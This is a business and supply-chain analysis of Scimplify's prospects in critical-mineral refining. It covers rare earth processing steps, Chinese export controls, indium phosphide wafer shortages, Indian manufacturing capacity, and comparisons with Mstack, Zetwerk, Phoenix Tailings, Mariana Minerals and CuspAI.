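The October statement reported by VCCircle does not include a site, a tonnage, a source of ore or scrap, or a product purity. How well batch organic plants suit metal purification therefore has to be judged from the equipment they normally contain.

| Step | What a batch organic plant can reuse | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolving | Glass-lined vessels, acid tanks, fume treatment | Crushers and mills |
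| Removing iron | Stirred vessels and filters | Instruments for trace metals |
| Separating neighbouring rare earths | Solvent tanks, pumps, fire protection | Long rows of mixer-settlers and their controls |
| Precipitating the product | Vessels, filters, dryers | Very little |
| Converting to oxide | Almost nothing | A high-temperature kiln |
| Making metal | Almost nothing | Molten-salt cells |
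| Finishing chip materials | Stills, for volatile compounds | Zone refiners, high-vacuum equipment, ultra-clean packaging |

An ordinary stirred vessel can do the job of one mixer-settler if operators mix the liquids, let them settle and drain off the lower one. With a separation factor of 200, three perfect stages would be enough for 99.9% purity, and a partner plant could manage that. For neodymium and praseodymium, the plant would have to store and track roughly a hundred portions of each liquid between turns in the vessel. That makes little sense when a purpose-built row of mixer-settlers does the same thing continuously.

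The best fit is probably magnet scrap of a single, known grade. In the magnets that CICERO processed, dysprosium and terbium made up only about 0.14% of the four target rare earths. Removing the iron and boron would therefore leave a neodymium–praseodymium mixture close to 99.9% pure, counting only those four metals, without solvent extraction. A partner plant could dissolve the powder, precipitate the rare earths as oxalate, and send the dried solid to a company with a kiln. But magnets for hot motors often contain several percent dysprosium, which is valuable enough that a recycler would want to separate it.

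Ore is harder to accommodate. Bastnäsite, the main mineral at Mountain Pass, contains fluorine, which acid can release as hydrogen fluoride. Hydrogen fluoride etched a reactor's glass lining in one of Laird's cases. A plant that makes drug ingredients in the same building would also have to convince its customers that no metal was getting into their products.

Waste is another difficulty. Lyon cites a 2014 estimate that conventional Chinese processing uses 11 tonnes of hydrochloric acid, 2.4 tonnes of sodium hydroxide and 120 tonnes of water per tonne of rare earth oxide. Neutralising that much sodium hydroxide with acid produces about 3.5 tonnes of salt. Many organic plants treat their wastewater with bacteria, which cope badly with very salty water, so a plant with spare reactors may still lack the capacity to treat the effluent.

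Some ores also leave radioactive residues. The solution from dissolved bastnäsite contains uranium and lead, and monazite, another common rare earth mineral, often contains several percent thorium. Separation leaves these elements in sludges and filter cakes, which may need a licence, shielding and permanent storage. India has historically reserved monazite processing for the state, largely for this reason. Scimplify could avoid the problem by buying scrap or a mixed rare earth salt with the thorium already removed, but it would then depend on the supplier.

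Making extractants, as Marshallton does, would suit the partner plants far better. Lyon quotes an estimate that a light rare earth circuit needs 214 cubic metres of PC88A solution for every 1,000 tonnes of oxide it makes a year. At the usual concentration, that solution contains about 98 tonnes of extractant, or around 50 two-tonne batches. The circuit reuses its solvent, so later orders would only replace losses. In 2020, when Lyon was buying TODGA from Marshallton, it was available only by the kilogram. Marshallton has since been scaling up an extractant for trials at several firms, according to Ames National Laboratory's *CMI partner scales new extractant for REE separation trials*.

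## Supply, price and trade data outside China

Scimplify's partner plants could make extractants or carry out some refining steps, but whether this would be profitable depends on the price of the Chinese product and how reliably buyers can get it. Most public data on prices and supply comes from the US Geological Survey (USGS) and the International Energy Agency (IEA).

### Mining and refining shares

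| Material | China's share of mining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet rare earths | About 60% | Above 90% |
| Tungsten | Over 75% | No reliable figure |
| Gallium | Not mined separately | 99% |
| Germanium | Not mined separately | Over 75% of capacity |
| Indium | Not mined separately | About 70% |

The rare earth figures come from IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*, which also reports that China makes almost 95% of permanent magnets, up from about half two decades ago. The tungsten figure is from Project Blue's *Will developments in China drive tungsten prices to new highs in 2026?* (2026), and the gallium figure is from Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), a USGS data sheet. The germanium figure is a minimum from a report cited by Business Standard (2025). The indium share is calculated from USGS's *Indium* (2026), which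 reports that China refined 760 of roughly 1,090 tonnes in 2025.

China refines a larger share of magnet rare earths than it mines because other countries send it their ore. Mines outside China produce about 40% of these metals, but refineries outside China process less than 10%, so Chinese plants must refine around three-quarters or more of what the rest of the world mines. Refining requires a long series of separation stages, which few companies elsewhere have built. The gap may persist, as the IEA projects that in 2035 mines outside the leading producer will supply nearly 50,000 tonnes a year, refineries under 40,000, and makers of metals, alloys and magnets about 18,000.

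Tungsten probably follows the same pattern. USGS's *Tungsten* (2026) lists China as the largest importer of tungsten concentrates as well as the largest producer, so China must process more than it mines. But USGS left tungsten out of a comparison of mining and processing because the metal's many processed forms are hard to track.

Gallium, germanium and indium are produced only as by-products. Refiners recover gallium while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts per million of gallium. Indium comes mostly from zinc, and germanium from zinc and coal. A higher gallium price doesn't lead anyone to mine more bauxite, so output can grow only if more refineries install recovery equipment. China's share therefore reflects the size of its aluminium and zinc industries and how many of its plants have that equipment.

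The IEA reports in its 2026 outlook that rare earth refining became slightly less concentrated in 2025, helped by new US projects and higher Malaysian output. For the other minerals it tracks, the leading country's average share rose from 70% in 2023 to 72%.

### Export controls in force in December 2026

| Date | Chinese measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
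| 2023 | Ban on exporting rare earth processing technology | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| February 2025 | Licences for indium phosphide, some other indium compounds and selected tungsten products | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, some battery materials and equipment, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

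Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in South Korea to suspend the October 2025 controls, and the suspension took effect that November for one year. On 9 November 2026, China's commerce ministry extended it by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The suspension never covered the April 2025 licences (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

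The April list covers dysprosium, terbium, samarium, gadolinium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, according to *Leapfrogging China's Critical Minerals Dominance* (Crebo-Rediker and Khan, 2026). The October list added europium, holmium, erbium, thulium and ytterbium. Neodymium and praseodymium are on neither list, so China does not license them individually. This is awkward for Scimplify because the rare earth product its partner plants could most easily make is a mixture of these two metals from magnet scrap. Dysprosium and terbium are harder to get, and recovering them separately needs equipment that organic chemical plants lack.

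China's gallium suspension also covers only the clause that banned sales to the US, and a separate ban on sales to military users or for military purposes remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). An American missile maker therefore still cannot buy Chinese gallium. An American chip maker can, but it needs a licence under the general rules for gallium and germanium, which date from 2023 and apply to every country.

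The 2023 technology ban covers both processing and refining technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. To build a refinery, Scimplify would have to buy separation know-how elsewhere or develop its own.

### How slow licences restrict supply

Under a licensing system, the exporter tells the ministry who will use the material and for what, then waits for approval before shipping. The ministry can limit exports just by approving them slowly. If customers order 100 tonnes a month and officials approve 60, the backlog grows by 40 tonnes a month, even if they eventually approve every application.

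Uncertain waiting times for licences also increase demand. Suppose a factory uses 100 wafers a month, and a licence that used to take one month now takes between one and four months. To be safe, the factory needs another three months' stock, or 300 wafers. If all buyers do this at once, they add a quarter of a year's demand to a market that is already short of supply.

The effects can reach factories quickly. The IEA reports that the April 2025 controls forced some carmakers to cut output or stop production for a time. *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, another USGS sheet (Johnston, 2026), reports that China had begun giving selected exporters general licences by December 2025. A general licence typically covers repeated shipments, so customers of those exporters have less reason to look for another supplier.

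The controls also favour companies that manufacture in China. Crebo-Rediker and Khan found that Chinese exports of finished magnets returned to roughly normal levels after a trade agreement in June 2025, but exports of rare earth metals and compounds stayed below earlier levels in most months. Similarly, exports of ammonium paratungstate, the intermediate for most tungsten products, fell to zero in early 2026, while exports of end products held up, according to SMM's *China’s Tungsten Exports Fall in January-February 2026, While Ore Imports Skyrocket*. Manufacturers outside China can still buy finished parts, but may struggle to get the materials to make their own. This is a point in favour of Scimplify's plan to sell such materials.

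### Price gaps at the Chinese border

European buyers were paying about five times the Chinese domestic price for gallium, dysprosium and terbium in spring 2026, and almost three times for germanium, according to the IEA. Most of the gap is probably due to China's export controls, since strong demand for chips or electric cars would raise prices in China too, and freight adds little to the cost of metals this valuable.

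Standard price series can miss price changes outside China. Johnston's average price for dysprosium oxide fell from $257 a kilogram in 2024 to $239 in 2025, the year China began licensing its export. Those figures come from trade price services and probably follow the Chinese market.

Tungsten prices rose for more than one reason. The price of ammonium paratungstate in Rotterdam doubled during 2025, from $331 to $675 per metric ton unit (10 kg of tungsten oxide), according to the USGS tungsten sheet. China began requiring export licences for tungsten that February, but it was also importing more ore, and Project Blue estimates that its mine output fell by 10% that year because of ageing mines and poorer ore.

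### Indium phosphide

Manufacturers use thin wafers of indium phosphide, a crystal, to make the lasers and light detectors in optical fibre links, which carry data between machines in AI data centres. *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026) reports that the average price of a six-inch wafer has risen by 250%, to $5,000, since China's export controls began in February 2025. That implies a starting price of about $1,430, close to the $1,400 that Stanciuc gives.

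China accounts for over 70% of primary indium but only about 10% of finished indium phosphide (InP) wafers, according to *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers* (Wang, 2026). The 10% probably counts only Chinese-owned producers. Chen and Mo put the combined share of Japan's Sumitomo Electric and the American company AXT at almost 80%, and that of Japan's JX Advanced Metals at around 10%. AXT, the second largest producer, makes most of its wafers in China and needs Chinese permits to export them, so China can restrict much more than 10% of the market.

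AXT's sales show the effects of both licensing and demand:

| Quarter | Total sales | Indium phosphide sales |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $18.0 million | $3.6 million |
| Q3 2025 | $28.0 million | $13.1 million |
| Q4 2025 | $23.0 million | Not given |
| Q1 2026 | $26.9 million | $13.6 million |
| Q2 2026 | $47.6 million | $30.7 million |
| Q3 2026 | $73.4 million | $54.3 million |

Export licensing clearly held back AXT's sales in 2025. The company received its first export permits only in late June. The next quarter, its indium phosphide sales more than tripled, and its total sales beat its forecast by at least $7 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q3 revenue far exceeds guidance* (2025). Demand is unlikely to have tripled in three months, so much of the increase must have been delayed orders leaving China.

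In the fourth quarter, however, AXT's sales were $23 million, below its forecast of $27–30 million, mainly because the ministry issued fewer permits than expected, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026). This shortfall of 15% to 23% is the clearest measure of the licensing effect because the forecast already accounted for the demand AXT could see, but it covers only one company for one quarter.

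By late 2026, demand had outgrown AXT's capacity. AXT was rationing wafers to all its customers inside China, even though they need no export licence, as Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reports. This suggests that licensing was not the only cause of the shortage. China provided over half of AXT's total revenue in the second quarter, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*.

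The comparison is imperfect because the controls may have moved some foreign demand into China. A Chinese laser maker can buy wafers without a licence and sell finished lasers abroad, and AXT says its Chinese customers are helping build AI infrastructure for the global market.

Even so, the indium phosphide (InP) shortage continued after China relaxed its licensing. New export approvals from late May 2026 brought only limited relief, according to *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026). In August, suppliers described further easing but also a severe shortage, according to *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026). Licensing probably explains much of the disruption in 2025, and AI demand most of the shortage by late 2026.

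These data don't show how much each cause contributed to the $3,600 price increase because they don't include the wafer price inside China. Demand explains most of the increase if Chinese laser makers also pay close to $5,000, while licensing explains most of it if they pay $2,000.

Supplying more indium would not solve the wafer shortage. A six-inch wafer about 0.65 mm thick weighs about 55 grams, including about 44 grams of indium. Even if indium cost $1,000 a kilogram, a $5,000 wafer would contain only $44 of it, before sawing losses. Most of the value comes from growing a nearly flawless crystal, which Scimplify has not said it can do. Refiners outside China also have spare indium capacity. According to USGS figures, they produced about 330 tonnes in 2025 and have capacity for 585, but they can use the rest only if they get enough indium-bearing zinc residues.

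Trimethylindium, a volatile compound that chip makers use to grow thin crystal layers on wafers, might suit Scimplify better. China's February 2025 controls cover both the compound and the wafers, according to *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026). Making trimethylindium, like making trimethylgallium, is closer to the usual work of an organic chemicals plant than refining metal is, but it requires very pure indium.

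### Indian capacity and raw materials

Srivastava has said that using India's existing chemical plants more fully could double the country's output of specialty chemicals. That would require the plants to be running at half their capacity or less on average. Capacity use across all Indian manufacturing has been around three-quarters in recent years, according to Reserve Bank of India surveys. At that level, running every plant at full capacity would raise output by about a third.

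The survey covers far more than specialty chemicals, and small contract plants may well have more idle capacity than the average factory. Indian producers have complained since 2023 of losing orders to cheap Chinese chemicals. Some idle capacity is therefore quite plausible, but to double output the plants would need more of it than the general figures suggest, and they would also need raw materials.

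India mined 2,900 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, according to Light Metal Age, or about 0.7% of the world's 390,000 tonnes. China mined 270,000 tonnes. India's reserves of 6.9 million tonnes are about 8% of the world total, so it could mine much more, but partner plants can't process that ore until it is extracted.

Many Indian plants also depend on Chinese inputs. According to Indian trade figures, China has supplied around 70% of India's imports of bulk drugs and drug intermediates in recent years. Scimplify built its business partly on drug intermediates, so some of its Indian products may be made from Chinese chemicals. The company has not published where its raw materials come from.

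Trade statistics can hide dependence on China. The United States imports rare earth compounds and metals from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia, but USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) notes that producers there started with concentrates and intermediates from Australia, China and elsewhere. US gallium imports more than doubled in 2025, although China banned gallium exports to the United States until November. Since China produces 99% of primary gallium, much of the imported metal was probably Chinese gallium that other countries had refined or stored.

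A magnet maker in Texas would still depend on China if its second supplier were a partner plant in Gujarat that purifies Chinese dysprosium oxide. The Chinese exporter would need a licence under the April 2025 rules and would have to name the final user. If the ministry delayed the licence, the Gujarat plant would have nothing to process. If the October 2025 rules take effect on 10 January as written, the plant might also need Chinese permission to ship its own product, since those rules cover foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths.

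Refineries also need large amounts of acid. China restricted sulphuric acid exports in May 2026 after war in the Middle East disrupted sulphur supplies. In some cases acid then overtook energy as the largest cost of processing critical minerals, according to the IEA.

To establish that Scimplify adds supply outside China, a buyer would need to know where the ore or scrap came from and who processed it at each step. A certificate of origin for the final product would not be enough.

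### Rules and public spending

The European Union has set a target that, by 2030, no single outside country should supply more than 65% of its annual consumption of any strategic raw material. China now provides more than 90% of the EU's rare earths, Stanciuc reports, so at least a quarter of consumption would have to move to other suppliers. The target applies to the EU as a whole, so an individual company could still buy everything from China. It also applies at each stage of processing. Indian metal made from Chinese oxide would help the EU diversify its metal supply but would still depend on Chinese oxide.

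The United States has relied more on public money. Johnston lists three loans from 2025: $150 million for a heavy rare earth separation plant at Mountain Pass in California, $80 million to a recycler in Indiana and $465 million to a mine in Brazil. The Defense Department has also guaranteed the owner of Mountain Pass at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium–praseodymium oxide. Unlike a construction loan, the guarantee protects the producer if Chinese competition pushes prices down. USGS describes a newer programme, Project Vault, as a stockpile focused on rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals.

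Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public finance to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times the 2023 total, but the IEA says far less has been paid out. It estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths alone would take about $60 billion over a decade. Scimplify's entire $25 million round would cover 0.04% of that, so the company could contribute only in small, specialised steps.

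US tariffs affect what an Indian supplier can charge. At the end of 2025, the ordinary US tariff was zero on most rare earth oxides, 3.7% on carbonates and 5% on metals. The US has also imposed country-wide tariffs. These reached 50% on most Indian goods in August 2025, with exemptions for many medicines and critical minerals, and have changed more than once since. Even a modest tariff matters to a company that pays others to manufacture. If Scimplify earned a 10% margin on a $100,000 shipment and had to absorb a 10% tariff, it would earn nothing. Tariffs therefore give Scimplify a commercial reason to use American plants, apart from security of supply.

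In November 2025 the Indian government approved a scheme worth 7,280 crore rupees, or roughly $800 million, to build factories that can make 6,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets a year. These magnets are about 30% rare earth by weight, so the factories would need around 1,800 tonnes of rare earth metal a year, mostly neodymium and praseodymium. Those two usually make up no more than about a quarter of Indian ore, so India's 2025 output would contain about 700 tonnes of them. India would have to mine far more, recycle or import. Companies that can purify scrap or imported concentrate could sell to these factories, as could Chinese suppliers of the same metals.

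Japan began supporting other suppliers after China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, notably by financing the Australian producer Lynas. It has also joined the US and Australia in a gallium project that would make about 100 tonnes a year and give the three governments part of the output, according to AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*. The project's full annual output would equal around 11% of world production in 2025.

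Japanese companies have a new reason to look for suppliers outside China. In February 2026, China put 20 Japanese organisations, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on a watch list because it could not verify who would use its exports and how, Global Times reports. This could help Scimplify as it expands into Japan. But if it used Chinese feedstock to supply a listed company, it would probably face the same questions about the final user.

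### What happens if Chinese supply returns

Gallium is the clearest example of the commercial risk. Schnebele estimates that China produced about 900 tonnes in 2025 but had capacity for 1,600. The unused capacity is seven times the planned output of the US–Australia–Japan project. If China let its plants export freely, they could undercut a new producer before it had repaid its loans. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing primary gallium between 2013 and 2016, probably because Chinese gallium had become so cheap.

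The market is also very small. US imports of gallium metal were worth about $15 million in 2025, less than Scimplify's $25 million round. In such a market, a new plant can meet much of the demand, but it can fail if one large customer switches supplier.

New refineries outside the dominant country cost from 20% to over 150% more to build and, on average, about 50% more to run, according to the IEA. If a Chinese refiner can make a kilogram of a metal for $100, a competitor elsewhere might need $150 to cover its running costs. The competitor makes a large profit if it can sell at five times the Chinese price. If export controls end and the price falls to $120, the competitor loses $30 per kilogram, while the Chinese refiner still makes $20.

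Prices could fall even if China keeps its controls, because producers are adding capacity. High indium phosphide prices helped raise AXT's gross margin from 22% to 56% in a year, and the company plans to double capacity again in 2027. Coherent is doubling its wafer capacity in Texas this year and intends to more than double it again by the end of 2027. Chinese producers are also expanding. Chen and Mo report that new plants usually take two to three years. A company that starts building now may therefore finish at the same time as the others.

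Buyers may pay extra for a second source of supply, much as they pay for insurance. The IEA calls this extra cost a "mineral security premium" and argues that many final products could absorb it. If rare earth prices tripled, a car would cost only 0.1% more, far less than the cost of stopping an assembly line.

The magnet maker, not the carmaker, usually buys the rare earths, which are about 40% of its costs. If it pays 50% more for them, its magnets cost 20% more to make, and it may lose the order to a Chinese competitor. The premium works only if the carmaker agrees to pay more for the magnets or a government covers the difference.

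Some electronics companies have paid in advance to secure supply. Coherent, one of Scimplify's customers, agreed to prepay AXT $22.3 million to reserve six-inch wafer capacity for three years (Wang, 2026, *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed*). The laser maker Lumentum has paid AXT $43.5 million under an agreement that runs to the end of 2031. But AXT manufactures in China, so these buyers were paying for scarce capacity and remained subject to Chinese licensing. The Taiwanese company LandMark's long-term contract with Sumitomo is better evidence of demand for a supplier outside China, though LandMark may simply have needed more wafers.

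Scimplify has some protection from a price fall because it rents most of its capacity. If Chinese trimethylindium or battery chemicals became cheap again, Scimplify could stop production and use the same plants for something else, although it would lose the money spent on development and customer approval. A separation line that it owned in the US would be harder to redeploy. Scimplify would be wise to get customers to commit to several years of purchases at a minimum price before building one.

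## How comparable companies have fared

Several companies have already tried parts of what Scimplify plans. Mstack, a chemicals supplier with laboratories in Hyderabad, relies on partner plants. Zetwerk and OfBusiness, where Scimplify's founders used to work, built large businesses selling goods that other firms make. Phoenix Tailings refines rare earths in its own plants in New England, and Mariana Minerals runs a copper mine in Utah. CuspAI and Orbital Industries use AI to look for new materials.

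| Company | Money raised | Main assets | Stage of production | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mstack | Undisclosed sum from Lightspeed and Alphawave | Laboratories in Hyderabad | Sells chemicals made by partners | Claims over 100 customers and an operating profit |
| Zetwerk | About $947 million from 2018 to April 2026, then a stock market listing | 26 factories | Full production, with 6,979 outside suppliers | Sales of about $1.7 billion in the year to March 2026, but negative operating cash flow |
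| Phoenix Tailings | $76 million by May 2025, $116.6 million by early 2026 | Small plants in Massachusetts and New Hampshire | Makes metal on a small scale | Opened its second plant about four months late |
| Mariana Minerals | $310 million in August 2026, about $400 million in all | A copper mine and refinery | Produces copper | Restarted mining in April 2026 |
| CuspAI | $400 million under negotiation in June 2026 | Design and simulation software | Research | Has large customers, but no material known to be in production |
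| Orbital Industries | $50 million in May 2026 | AI models for materials | Research | No material known to be in production |

This is a small and skewed sample. Reporters cover funding rounds and plant openings, but a chemicals start-up that ran out of money might close without press coverage, so the typical company has probably done worse than those in the table. The products also sell differently, since copper can be sold to almost anyone at an exchange price, while a magnet maker has to approve each rare earth supplier. The cases are more useful for seeing what each step costs than for estimating Scimplify's chances.

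### Mstack's claim of days

Mstack makes a bolder claim than Scimplify. When it launched its Chemstack AI platform in September 2025, it promised to cut the time to develop and commercialise a chemical from about 18 months to days, according to CFOtech Asia's *Mstack launches Chemstack AI to speed up chemical manufacturing* (2025). Separate parts of the platform organise the chemical literature, propose and rank synthesis routes (RetroRank), and choose laboratory experiments by Bayesian optimisation.

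Mstack gave two performance figures, both for RetroRank. Its "Top-1 accuracy" is 72.6%, which usually means that the program's first suggestion matches the reaction chemists recorded in that share of test cases. Its "exact match recall" is 98.6%, which presumably means that the recorded reaction appears somewhere among the suggestions. Such tests usually cover a single backward step, so matches for a whole route would be rarer.

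Neither figure measures time. The best support for Mstack's claim comes from Roche's experiments with Bayesian optimisation, but those took four weeks, longer than "days", and stopped at gram scale.

To get from 18 months to ten days, Mstack would have to fit every step that AI does not speed up into less than 2% of the original schedule. A plant batch and its tests could take all ten days, leaving no time for shipping. The claim is believable if it refers to planning a route and choosing the first experiments. Mstack has not backed the broader version with a named chemical and dates for the request, the first plant batch and the delivery.

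CFOtech Asia also reports that Mstack's revenue grew tenfold, without giving the starting figure, and that some of its farm chemical customers have moved purchases away from China. Besides their interest in AI, Mstack and Scimplify both have chemists in Hyderabad and sell to buyers who want an alternative to Chinese suppliers. Those advantages could explain both companies' fast growth even if neither's software worked especially well.

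### Margins and working capital at Zetwerk and OfBusiness

Zetwerk had to publish detailed accounts because it listed on the Indian stock exchanges in October 2026. Venture Intelligence reports that the company began as a marketplace without factories and later started buying and building them. In its August prospectus, Zetwerk lists 26 factories of its own in India, Spain, Germany and the United States. It reports sales of 15,913 crore rupees for the year to March 2026, up 40% after a fall of 8% the year before. Manufacturing brought in 59% of sales, and trading in metals and petrochemicals brought in the rest.

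Zetwerk keeps little of this money as profit. m.Stock's *Zetwerk Manufacturing Businesses IPO*, a stockbroker's summary, gives an adjusted margin of 2.65% before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Adjusted profit before tax was 45.7 crore rupees, or about 0.3% of sales, according to Energetica India. Zetwerk reported a net loss of 1,606 crore rupees, but most of it came from an adjustment to managers' stock options and a provision for a construction business it is leaving, neither of which used cash that year.

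At a 2.65% margin, Scimplify's claimed $200 million run rate would leave about $5 million a year. Scimplify could well do better, because commodity trading probably pulls down Zetwerk's average, and customers pay more for a chemical that few plants can make. But Scimplify also has to pay for chemists and failed projects.

Growth at a company like Zetwerk also uses up cash, because it often pays suppliers before its customers pay it. In March 2026, customers owed Zetwerk 2,330 crore rupees, equal to 53 days of sales, and it held 1,250 crore in inventory. It owed suppliers 2,199 crore. That left Zetwerk with about 1,380 crore of working capital to finance, or 8.7% of annual sales.

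If Scimplify needs the same proportion as Zetwerk, sales of $200 million would tie up about $17 million. Tripling sales again, to $600 million, would take another $35 million, more than the whole October round. Scimplify may get better payment terms than Zetwerk, or it may wait longer to be paid because its goods travel to the US by sea. Either way, it will have to fund ordinary growth from the same money as its laboratories and rare earth equipment.

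Zetwerk's operations used more cash than they generated in each of the last three years, and the shortfall grew from 282 crore rupees to 682 crore even as its adjusted margin improved. Its borrowings reached 1,936 crore, and it planned to use up to 1,800 crore from its listing to pay down debt.

OfBusiness, the raw materials supplier, has been more profitable. In the year to March 2024 it made a profit of roughly 600 crore rupees on revenue of about 19,300 crore, a margin of around 3%. Part of that profit came from its lending arm, Oxyzo, so the margin on goods was lower.

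Zetwerk's accounts also show that it has 6,979 outside suppliers, but the ten largest account for 38% of its total expenses. Some of those ten are probably metal producers that supply the trading business. Even so, Scimplify could have more than 500 partner plants and still depend on a handful of them.

Its sales have also become more concentrated, with the ten largest customers providing 36% in the latest year, up from 22% two years earlier. But repeat customers brought in 80% of manufacturing revenue. Scimplify has not yet published a comparable figure.

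While Santhosh reports sixfold US growth for Scimplify, the percentages in Zetwerk's prospectus imply that its American sales fell from about 2,660 crore rupees to 2,280 crore over two years. The drop came in the year to March 2025, before the large US tariffs on Indian goods. Zetwerk sells different products, so this doesn't contradict Santhosh, but it shows that cheap Indian manufacturing doesn't guarantee American growth.

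Zetwerk's shares fell below their issue price on the first day of trading, valuing the company at $2.7 billion (VCCircle, *Zetwerk slips below IPO price in debut, valued at $2.7 bn*, 2026). That is about 1.6 times its latest annual sales, at 95 rupees to the dollar, while Scimplify was valued at 1.25 times its run rate. Scimplify's investors seem to have priced it much like a company that organises manufacturing.

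### Phoenix Tailings and its output targets

Phoenix Tailings, a spin-out from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began making rare earth metals in Massachusetts in 2023. In May 2025 it announced a $76 million round for a larger plant in Exeter, New Hampshire, with a planned capacity of 500 tonnes of metal a year, starting at 200 tonnes that summer, according to Argus Media's *Phoenix Tailings raises $76mn for US REE plant*.

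Phoenix Tailings missed the start date for its Exeter plant. It had earlier planned to begin operating there in June, as Argus Media's *BMW, Yamaha invest in RE start-up Phoenix Tailings* reported, and later aimed for July. China's export controls that spring led the company to shift towards the heavier rare earths, and its chief executive, Nick Myers, blamed the delay on changes in global supply chains, according to NHPR's *Exeter’s new metal production company delays opening, shifts production* (2025). The company was also still waiting for its final operating permits.

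Phoenix Tailings opened its Exeter plant in October 2025 and said it would initially make 200 tons a year and could expand to more than 1,000. Both figures are intended capacity, and the company has not published how much metal it has sold.

In August 2026, Tang and colleagues reported that Anthony Balladon, Phoenix's chief commercial officer, put capacity at about 200 kilograms a year. He expected it to reach about 5 tons within three months and 120 tons in 2027 or 2028. If he meant the whole company, Phoenix had a thousandth of the capacity it had announced for Exeter ten months earlier.

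He may have meant samarium alone, since the figures follow a remark about how much of it American weapons makers need. That reading fits the other numbers better. Phoenix already claimed a plant with a capacity of 40 tonnes a year in 2025, and 120 tons would cover the 50 to 100 tons of samarium that Balladon said the US defence sector uses. But the headline applied the 200 kilograms to the whole refinery. Either way, there is no public evidence that Exeter has produced metal at a rate of 200 tons a year, let alone 500.

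The Exeter plant also handles only part of rare earth production. It mainly turns powder already rich in rare earths into metal, according to WBUR's *One of the country's few rare earth processing plants opens* (2025). Phoenix says none of its inputs come from China, but it would not say who supplies the powder.

Phoenix needs far more money to separate rare earths on a large scale. Chowdhry reports in *Phoenix Tailings And U.S. Department Of War Launch About $1 Billion Initiative* that the Pentagon has conditionally agreed to lend the company $500 million for its Freedom Facility, as part of a financing plan of about $1 billion. The loan still depends on legal, financial and technical checks.

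In October 2026, Phoenix announced a $375 million plant in Rochester, New York, due to make over 4,400 tons of rare earth oxides a year by 2028, according to The Northern Miner's *Phoenix Tailings to build $375M rare earth plant in New York* (2026). The Freedom Facility is due to start the same year, so Rochester may be its site. If Phoenix keeps to that date, it will reach large-scale production about ten years after its founding in 2018.

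Phoenix isn't unusually slow. Smith (2026) reports in *Phoenix Tailings to build $375-million rare earths facility in New York state* that most of the new rare earth capacity planned in the US won't start until 2027 or later.

### Faster starts at existing sites

Mariana Minerals started production much sooner by buying an existing site. Its founder, Turner Caldwell, spent about a decade at Tesla, where he managed the battery minerals unit, according to *Horowitz-backed firm to revive idled Utah copper mine*. In the last quarter of 2025, the company bought Lisbon Valley, a Utah operation that had produced copper since 2009. Mining there had stopped in late 2024, but the refinery was still running. Mariana Minerals (2026) announced the restart of mining in April 2026, four to seven months after the purchase.

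Mariana describes the site as the first to use autonomous tools in mining, refining and construction under one software system. The tools may cut costs, but they don't explain the quick start, since the company took over a site that already had permits, a pit and a working refinery. Because the previous owner ran the same mine without the software, Mariana could compare output and cost per tonne before and after introducing it. That would be a better test of industrial AI than anything Scimplify or Mstack has published, though changes in the ore and the copper price would complicate the comparison.

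Mariana raised $310 million in August 2026, after the restart. Investors valued the company at $1.5 billion, according to *Mariana Minerals raises $310m to run AI mines in the US* (Dina, 2026). Cooley's *Mariana Minerals Raises $310 Million Series B* (2026) puts the total raised for the company and its projects at about $400 million. Mariana still has to expand production at Lisbon Valley. It wants to produce 50,000 tonnes of copper a year there by 2030, partly from other deposits on the site and from scrap, according to Mining Technology.

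Solvay, the Belgian chemicals group, is a closer comparison because it works with rare earths. It stopped separating them at its La Rochelle plant in the 2000s. Tang and colleagues report that it resumed with neodymium and praseodymium after China's April 2025 export controls, and added samarium, dysprosium and terbium in 2026. Arnold Magnetic Technologies, an American magnet maker, now buys from the plant at prices above China's, because magnets are a small part of the cost of a weapon.

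Scimplify says it also works by reusing equipment. India has plenty of organic chemical plants to choose from, but there are very few plants for rare earths. Ian Lange, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines, told WBUR that probably two or three places outside China could do the metal-making that Phoenix does at Exeter.

### CuspAI and Orbital Industries

The British company CuspAI sells help with materials research. Its software proposes designs and tests them in simulations, and its first customers include the chip equipment maker ASML, Meta and Hyundai, according to *AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round* (Deutscher, 2026). In April 2026 it released a free simulation toolkit that it says makes some research tasks 49 times faster. That speed-up applies to computer work, and making a simulated material still requires a production recipe and a plant.

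The June report put CuspAI's valuation at $2.6 billion, in a deal that had not yet closed. That is ten times Scimplify's valuation and almost the same as Zetwerk's, although Zetwerk has 26 factories and CuspAI has no material known to be in production. Investors will pay a great deal for AI in materials when they think the software is the main product.

Orbital Industries also appears to be at the research stage, judging by coverage of its $50 million round. Tech Times' *Orbital Industries Raises $50M to Use AI for Discovering Exotic New Materials* (2026) describes the company's work as choosing promising candidate materials for laboratories to make and test, and names no customer or finished product. Making the materials may be harder than choosing them, as the poor recipes in Material Discovery Bench suggest.

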